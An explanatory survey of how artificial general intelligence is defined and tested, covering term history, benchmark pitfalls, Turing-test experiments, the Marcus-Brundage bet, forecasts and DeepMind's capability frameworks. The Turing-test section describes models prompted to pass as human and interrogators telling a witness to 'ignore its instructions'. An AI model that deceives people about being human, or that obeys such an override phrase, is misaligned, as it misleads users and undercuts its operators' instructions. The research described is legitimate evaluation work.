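# Defining and testing human-level and strategic AI capability

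## What human-level and strategic capability can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. The term distinguishes these systems from programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers disagree about how wide the range has to be, which people the system has to match, and how to test whether it does. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

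Strategic capability is a narrower idea. It is the ability to reach goals over long periods while other people and organisations pursue their own. A system can do well on many short problems with known answers and still lack this ability.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included managing a mine, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He did not require the systems to be conscious or to have any competence beyond what the job demanded.

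Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, and Legg's suggestion replaced it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001; Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers it as 2002 or so. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but philosophers already used that term for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Its opposite, "weak AI", was also an odd label for a chess champion like IBM's Deep Blue.

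Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a contrast with narrow AI. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term caught on among computer scientists frustrated by what they saw as a narrowing of their field. The book's definition stressed self-understanding, autonomy and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when a system was created, and did not mention human performance. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. Much current usage does not distinguish between generality and level.

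### The choices behind a definition

Anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people has to say which people. The standard could be the median adult or a working expert in each field. The proposed concept of a "strategically superhuman agent" sets a higher standard, the best human groups. Burnell and colleagues suggest comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, because real-world work draws on abilities that people usually develop in adulthood and through schooling.

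The range of tasks matters as much. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, predicted in 2026 that AGI would come within a couple of years and handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Nursing and plumbing fall outside that range. A definition may also concern how quickly a system learns, regardless of its current skill. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do.

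A test can assess a model alone or the whole system built around it. People rarely use a model on its own, since products add instructions, memory, search and other software. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may not be separable. They concede that this has an awkward result, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

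Definitions also differ on whether one success is enough. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here. The working definition, which R&D World calls modest, was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that is popular for a while and then fades. One lucky agent among thousands would meet that definition, but an employer would want to know how often the agent fails. Finally, a definition can require either an ability or an effect on the world, such as a change in what firms produce or whom they hire. An able system can have little effect if price, law or distrust keeps it idle, and a mediocre one can displace many workers if it is cheap.

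The example below uses an invented system and made-up scores from 0 to 100 to show how much these choices matter. The specialists in each task do it for a living or as a serious pursuit, and everyone has had five practice rounds at the board game.

| Task | System | Median adult | Median specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | 80 | 30 | 85 |
| Repairing a computer program | 90 | 10 | 80 |
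| Reading a floor plan | 45 | 70 | 85 |
| Playing an unfamiliar board game | 45 | 50 | 70 |
| Average | 65 | 40 | 80 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the system scores above the median adult and below the specialists. On contracts and programs alone, it averages 85 and the specialists average 82.5, so it would be above expert level under a definition limited to that kind of office work. It would not meet a definition that requires matching the median adult on every task, because it scores lower on floor plans and the board game.

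Software that measures distances in an image might raise the AI's floor-plan score to 75, but that score counts only if the definition covers the whole system, including the added software. Two hundred rounds of practice might raise its board-game score to 50, which counts only if speed of learning does not matter. If a score of 90 on programs means that it repairs nine in ten, and its failures are independent, it repairs five in a row only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). That may be too seldom for anyone to leave it unsupervised.

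### The vocabulary of testing

If someone chose the exact contracts, programs, plans and games and decided how to mark them, the table would become a small benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The columns for people are human baselines, meaning the measured performance of a stated group on the same tasks under stated conditions. These conditions are easy to get wrong. For example, if the system had measuring software for the floor plans and the adults had to judge by eye, the comparison would favour the system for reasons unrelated to skill. Burnell and colleagues therefore want people and systems to have the same instructions, answer format and tools.

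Contamination occurs when a system is trained on test items or their answers. It inflates the score, just as a leaked exam paper inflates a student's mark. A system trained on a public website containing the faulty programs and their repairs could score 90 from memory. The usual defence is to keep the test items private, but Burnell and colleagues point out that many of the good existing benchmarks are fully public.

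A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so a system much better at mathematics could score at most 2.4 points higher.

The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test and controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. It can greatly affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

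Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The standard worry is about IQ tests, on which language models already score above the human average. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that puzzle-solving at best goes along with wider abilities in humans, and need not do so in machines. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found a similar gap for the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of abstract pattern puzzles. Models with higher scores did not reliably do better on practical tasks or rank higher on LMArena, a site where users vote for the models they prefer. This is evidence against using ARC-AGI scores as a guide to usefulness. It is weaker evidence that the puzzles fail to measure abstract reasoning, since users may prefer an answer for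 its tone or length.

The invented system has a jagged profile, far above the median adult on some tasks and below on others, and an average score hides this. Dhar and colleagues observe that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, a difference that matters to anyone choosing between them. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can also give wildly different results on repeated attempts at the same task, especially one with many steps, so a single run is poor evidence of whether it can do the task.

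### Assistant-style and strategic tasks

Suppose a user uploads a forty-page supply contract and asks an AI system for the clauses on late delivery. The user has supplied the goal, the material and the end point. Nobody else reacts while the system works, and the user can check the answer against the contract in a few minutes.

Now suppose a ferry company is losing passengers to a rival and puts a system in charge of its recovery. Recovery could mean more passengers, more profit or just survival, and the system has to work out with the owners which they want. It does not know why passengers left and must decide how much effort to spend finding out. The rival cuts its fares in reply. The port, the crew's union and the regulator have their own plans. A ship ordered this year will not carry passengers for three years. By then fuel prices and the rival's fleet will have changed, and it will be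 hard to tell whether the order was a good decision or a lucky one. Some of the best moves may rest on a distant connection, an inference from facts in separate parts of the problem that no source has combined. For example, the rival's berth lease may run out in the month its largest ship is due for a refit, but the lease is recorded in a port register and the refit in a shipyard's schedule.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) has a notation that captures part of the difference. It defines a task as an environment paired with a rule that scores what happens in it. A goal has to be compiled into a task, and any exchange needed to refine the goal counts as a cost. The user has already done the compiling for the contract, but the ferry system has to do much of it itself. An error at that stage can outweigh good work afterwards. For example, a flawless plan to maximise passenger numbers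 could bankrupt the company.

Contract questions make convenient benchmark items because a tester can run hundreds in an afternoon against one answer key. The ferry company makes a poor one because a single run takes years and no second company faces the same rival in the same state. Testers could therefore get a human baseline under equal conditions only in a simulation, where the result depends on how closely the artificial rival behaves like a real one. Although Huang was ready to declare AGI achieved, he put the odds of 100,000 of his app-building agents building Nvidia at 0 per cent. His estimate is an opinion, not a measurement, but it distinguishes a quick success from running a company among competitors for decades.

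### Whether "human-level" has a reference point

Majumdar argues that the phrase "human-level" cannot define anything. People differ in ability, culture, schooling and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to add up abilities, and no fixed budget of time and equipment for the comparison. Even a standard based on a representative group would not be general, because human abilities are uneven, and people fail at large-scale arithmetic that any machine can do.

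In Majumdar's mathematics, a system A can count as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ that gives each task its weight, a performance measure Π and a resource budget B. Average performance is then

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)],

the expected score on a task τ drawn from μ. Much depends on μ. With equal weights, the invented system leads the median adult by 65 to 40. Put 45 per cent of the weight on floor plans, 45 per cent on the board game and 5 per cent on each of the other two tasks, and the adult leads by 56 to 49, although no individual score has changed.

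Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy a system's AGI status because of "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which its performance drops sharply. How serious this is depends on what counts as small. If testers replace 1 per cent of the tasks, an average score on a scale of 0 to 100 can fall by at most one point, so only a system already close to the threshold can lose its status. If they alter every task slightly, for instance by rewording it, the score could fall much further, which is the real concern in practice. Another result is that no computable procedure, including the system's own self-assessment, can certify AGI correctly for every system. This resembles Rice's theorem, by which no program can settle every non-trivial question about how other programs behave. Testers can still estimate a system's success rate from a sample of tasks.

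Chilson and Schwitzgebel, both philosophers, argue against the idea that AI moves along a single line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. In their view the human standard shifts, as it did when chess stopped counting as a mark of intellect after machines mastered it. The standard is also vague, because one reasonable formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 and an equally reasonable one a very different figure. And it is arguably arbitrary, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which mixes superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, sometimes within one field. On this view, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people have with optical illusions. Neither an error like this nor a high IQ score is enough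 to settle whether a system has general intelligence.

Their case against a single scale is strong when profiles cross, as they do in the table, but weaker when they don't. A system that outscored the specialists on all four tasks would rank above them however the tasks were weighted, and the dispute would then be about whether four tasks were enough.

The reply to both arguments is to state the population and the tasks. Majumdar argues that AGI claims are undefined until someone supplies the missing terms, which implies that a claim with those terms can be true or false. Burnell and colleagues supply a population and a method of comparison. Dhar and colleagues would drop the word "intelligence" and report how broadly and reliably a model performs over a stated range of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves allow judgements of generality relative to the goals and environments that interest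 the person asking. A tester can check the claim that a model "matches the median adult with a secondary education on these forty tasks, with these tools". The claim covers only those people and tasks, and choosing the tasks remains a matter of judgement. A firm that wants contracts drafted and a defence ministry worried about military planning have good reason to choose different tasks, and the ministry would learn very little from a pass on the firm's list.

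## The Turing test and later lists of set tasks

In the oldest test of human-level AI, a human judge chooses the questions, so there is no set list of tasks. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to answer and replaced it with a party game. In the original game, an interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version most researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to come across as the human.

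Turing argued that if interrogators cannot tell a machine from a person, nobody has grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not. He expected the imitation game to be demanding, since an interrogator could bring up almost any subject, and his sample questions covered poetry, arithmetic and chess. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Some later contest organisers turned this forecast into a pass mark of fooling 30 per cent of the judges. In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33 per cent, which the event's organiser considered a pass.

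### The three-party experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who ran their experiments at UC San Diego, used a higher bar. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes their earlier online test, in which each interrogator spoke to one witness and decided whether it was human. Interrogators accepted OpenAI's GPT-4 as human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt, and real people in 66 per cent. A weakness of this design is that an interrogator can call every witness human. With two witnesses side by side, the interrogator has to choose between them, and a machine that wins half the time is indistinguishable from a person.

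*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the results of this three-party test, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer replication. The original study had 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a service that recruits paid participants online. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen, and each round lasted up to five minutes. The median game had eight messages and took 4.2 minutes.

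The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. A minimal prompt told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included some recent news and the rules of the game. A longer "persona" prompt also instructed it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each system's win rate, the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human over the real person.

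| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

ELIZA was included to check whether the interrogators were guessing, which could also produce a win rate near 50 per cent. They rejected ELIZA three times in four, which they would not have done by guessing. The evidence is strongest for GPT-4.5 with the persona, whose win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups. LLaMa's 45 per cent among undergraduates is weaker evidence, because it counts as a pass only by not being significantly below 50 per cent.

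The replication used 15-minute games and 205 new Prolific participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, and won 59 per cent of its games. LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Tripling the time therefore did not let interrogators reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa from a human, although an hour or a day might.

The old 30 per cent mark looks very lenient beside these figures. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt would have met it, even though interrogators picked the real person in almost two games out of three. ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among the Prolific participants.

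### Why the pass did not settle the question

Few researchers treated the result as proof of general intelligence, and the transcripts help to explain why. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style, such as a typing error. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a real person, so a model that knows a great deal has to hide its knowledge. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the test is increasingly a measure of "humanlikeness".

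The effect of the prompt is also a reason to doubt that the test measures intelligence. The persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it any better at reasoning. With the minimal prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, and nobody thinks the two are about equally intelligent. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions and that developers could train the persona into the model. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system passed, but it does not establish how much passing has to do with intelligence. They add that surface tricks cannot fully explain a pass, because the machine must seem more human than a real person at least half the time. But they concede that the people it competed against might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

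Some scholars give the result more weight. Johnson, writing for the University of California, discusses it alongside a Comment in *Nature* by four UC San Diego academics, who argue that AI has already reached human-level general intelligence. They base this on a much wider range of abilities than those shown in five minutes of chat.

### Jobs, coffee and degrees

Other proposals require the machine to do something useful instead of passing as human. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested an employment test, which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In the coffee test, attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, which involves finding the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug. Goertzel's student test requires a robot to enrol at a university,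 take the same classes as other students and earn a degree.

The AGI Society lists all three as proposed tests, though they would show quite different things. No text-only system could make the coffee, however capable it was, while a robot with enough practice in kitchens might make it and be able to do nothing else. A degree tests a wider range of abilities, but universities set similar exams every year and many past papers are online. The employment test is the broadest and gives a scale instead of a single pass mark, but someone has to decide what counts as acceptable work in every occupation, and the list of occupations keeps changing.

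Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online education company Coursera, has proposed a shorter test of the same kind, the Turing-AGI test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). The subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional and has a computer with internet access, a browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, which can be anything the subject can do through the computer, and does not reveal it in advance. For instance, the judge could train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

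Ng considers secrecy important because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to published test sets. He also wants to avoid deception. He says that in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, imitating human typing errors may have helped programs more than intelligence did. He would welcome a public failure because he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI mislead students choosing a subject and executives choosing investments.

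Ng does not fix the number of judges or jobs, and the result depends heavily on both. A system that was good only at call-centre work would pass if the judge happened to choose that job. Each trial takes several days, which also limits how many can be run. Even passing on ten different jobs out of ten would leave a wide margin of doubt, because a system that could do only 74 per cent of jobs would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result (0.74 to the tenth power).

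### The Marcus-Brundage bet

A written list of tasks makes the standard public before anyone tries to meet it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, drew one up for a bet in December 2024. Under the terms published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage would give $20,000. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

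The two bettors would expect ordinary adults to be able to do the first four tasks. The next two need experts, and the last four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The bettors left out physical tasks. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide the bet, with broad discretion over the evidence. The right-hand column includes the few standards that the bet specifies, which cover obituaries and proofs, and checks that a careful panel could reasonably add.

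| Task | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Answers about films released after the system's training, compared with viewers' answers |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | The same for new novels, with several readers agreeing on the answers |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventions | Pieces of *New York Times* obituary length and quality, with every fact traced to a reliable source |
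| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Play on newly released games, compared with first-time human players |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Blind ratings by lawyers and a check of every citation |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Several complete programs that pass hidden tests and do not just join existing libraries |
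| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | Blind comparison with prize-winning books, and a record of any human help |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Blind comparison with nominated screenplays, and the same record |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Confirmation by other scientists, and proof that the system did nearly all the work |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify | Success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, with a check that each formal statement means the same as the original |

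The pass mark is high. A system that did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need to do two of the last four, which hardly any human could do. A reader who commented on the bet similarly said that a Nobel-calibre discovery is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Failing this list is therefore poor evidence that a system falls short of an ordinary person.

People already use language models to draft biographies, briefs and programs, but everyday use provides little evidence on the bet's conditions, which concern reliability. A panel would need error counts on a fixed sample. There is more evidence on the video games. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast had Astra play through the puzzle game Portal, which took 3,336 calls to software tools. Portal came out in 2007 and walkthroughs are widely available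 online, so this is weak evidence of how Astra would do on a new game. The unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 provide better evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the more favourable harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. However, these environments are much smaller than a commercial video game.

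Mathematics bears on the last two tasks. The AGI Society notes that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased internal model produced the proof, and Astra converted it into a verifiable form. If the proof survives scrutiny, it would be a serious candidate for the discovery task, which, like the Einstein test, requires a major new idea. One formalised proof is still far from 20 out of 20. It also matters that two models were involved, because the bet rules out ten completely separate systems but leaves open how many related ones may share the work.

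Marcus has since cited the list in his reply to Huang's claim that AGI has arrived. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction for 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks. Early that year, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83 per cent chance of winning.

### How definitions move the forecast date

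Metaculus is a website where people forecast the answers to questions with fixed rules for settling them. Its question on "weakly general AI" uses a list of four tasks. The early wording in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires one system that can do the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for text-only conversation;
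- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to know what "it" refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

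The system must be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe its progress in the game. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question. The question's author and two experts vote on any dispute.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four tasks as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. His count is too generous, because the question requires a single system. The limit on SAT exams is also hard to verify for a model trained on much of the public web. A five-minute chat with volunteers may be easier than the Loebner standard, which *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial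 one.

In September 2025 the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 12 November 2027. By 26 July 2026 it had moved to 23 August 2028, even though AI was progressing rapidly. Forecasters may have been allowing for the chance that nobody would bother to run the exact test.

A separate question about the "first general AI system" sets harder tasks, and *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* presents the two lists together. The Turing test in this version lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try hard to expose the machine. The system must also direct a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90 per cent on a wide-ranging set of exam questions, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems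 at the first attempt. The median forecast in July 2026 was October 2032, about four years later than for the weaker question.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that it arrives before 2100 is 80 per cent, so someone who held both expert views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent.

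At the other extreme, the software designer Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did short intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. By that standard, AGI arrived in 2023. Differences in definition do not explain the whole range of dates, since the institute and Metaculus draw on different people. The two Metaculus questions can be compared more directly, and the robot and the tougher Turing test probably account for much of the delay between them.

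### Fixed lists and moving standards

Once a list is public, developers can train for it. New films and unseen games protect the Marcus-Brundage tasks against memorised answers, but a developer could still practise on thousands of older films with similar questions. The bet allows some tailoring to each task, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges may also consider how general the winning systems are.

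An open-ended test avoids this problem but depends on the judge. Goostman and GPT-4.5 both did well with a young persona, and an interrogator might excuse a young person's odd phrasing and gaps in knowledge. The evidence on how much it would help to have better judges is mixed. In the 2023 experiment, interrogators who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate, but the later three-party studies found no consistent effect of either. The most accurate interrogators in the three-party test typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Few people tried these tactics, and those who did may simply have been better at the game. Ng's judges would at least be able to assess work done over several days, which is harder to fake than a personality.

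The main argument for a fixed list is that people otherwise change the standard after a machine meets it, as they did with chess. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes the scant news coverage of GPT-4.5's pass to this habit. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the transcripts gave people a good reason to think less of the test. A list written in advance doesn't show whether a reason for changing the standard is good, but with one in place, anyone who wants a new standard has to say openly that they are changing the old one.

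Marcus and Brundage have revised their own tasks. After a mathematician objected to the proof task, they limited it to papers that rely on results already in formal libraries, or close to them, and set the pass mark at 20 out of 20. They also added the *New York Times* standard for obituaries. Both changes are visible on the original page, so readers can see that the first made the task easier and judge whether the second made it harder.

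## Scoring AI against the range of human cognitive abilities

A Turing test or a list like Marcus and Brundage's ends in a pass or a fail, which gives little idea of where or by how much a system fell short. Researchers have also tried to place AI systems within the range of human performance, one ability at a time. Google DeepMind has published two such schemes. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published another, which gives each system a single score out of 100.

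### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed DeepMind's first scheme, Levels of AGI, in *Position*. The scheme grades a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. The table gives the levels with some of the paper's 2023 examples.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
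|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
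| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent adults. The invented system in the opening section beat the median specialist at repairing programs but not at the other three tasks, so it would not be Competent AGI. The rating depends heavily on who counts as skilled. The specialists in that example draft contracts for a living, but if everyone who had ever drafted a contract counted, the median would probably fall, and the system's score of 80 might be enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, makes the related criticism that the link between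 percentiles and levels needs further specification.

The share of tasks that a system must pass is also unsettled. Morris and colleagues write that it must reach the standard on "most" tasks, but they expect the required share of a benchmark to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 60 per cent of tasks would be Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but Emerging AGI if the share must be very high. They did not propose a benchmark, because they thought people from many disciplines and organisations should help choose the tasks. They wanted testers to keep adding new tasks, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

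The scheme requires metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not consciousness, a robot body or actual use in the economy. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI most closely matches many older definitions, including Legg's, and that OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional AGI.

*Levels of AGI* rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Emerging AGI. They were already Competent at short essays and simple programs but not at mathematics or factual accuracy. A revision in September 2025 renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and still marked Competent AGI as not yet achieved, but it kept the old examples and so does not rate the systems of 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that the best systems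 had still not reached Competent AGI. In his view, they were worse than almost everyone at running projects that last more than a couple of days, at visual navigation, at dealing with people who try to cheat them, and at learning from more than about a week of experience.

Another criticism is that Morris and colleagues' table has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, with nothing between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes this objection to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), who use five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The objection seems right, since a system that can do all office work but nothing else does not fit well in either column.

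Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale. At the lowest level, a person does everything without AI. At successive levels, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, and finally an agent that acts alone. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people still choose how much to hand over. For example, someone learning to drive needs a car that doesn't drive itself, even if self-driving cars are excellent. Because the scales are separate, a company cannot raise a system's AGI level just by removing human supervision.

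### DeepMind's cognitive framework

The 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Levels of AGI, is more specific about what to test. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, and the last two in the table are composites that draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from images, sound and text | Recognising who is speaking |
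| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | Controlling a mouse |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning by watching someone else |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk once in the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for some observations |
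| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | Estimating the chance that an answer is right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning, or resisting a habit |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions within a domain | Proposing a scientific hypothesis |
| Social cognition | Interpreting and responding to other people | Negotiating with someone whose goals conflict |

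In the first of the evaluation's three stages, testers give the system a broad set of tasks, several for each faculty. Each task should isolate a particular ability so that a failure can be traced to it. The tasks should be kept private, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for machines. The formats should vary because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score independently of the faculty being tested.

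A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Levels of AGI instead compares a system with people skilled in each task. A mediocre programmer might beat nine in ten adults from a representative sample at repairing code but score below the median programmer.

In the last stage, testers combine the results within each faculty and calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. They could average the task scores, or use a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each person or system. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost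 anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because even a good sample misses some of the human range.

An even profile is a demanding standard. A system above the median on all ten faculties would beat at least half the sample on each one, but not the same half every time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them (0.5 to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, however. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Most people would therefore have at least one of the "significant weaknesses" that count against an AI system.

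Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, for the reasons given in the opening section, but they admit that tools can make a test measure the wrong ability. If a system can look up historical events online, a history quiz tests how well it searches rather than its memory. Giving human participants the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the quiz then tests how well both groups search, so testers have to decide which tools to allow for each task.

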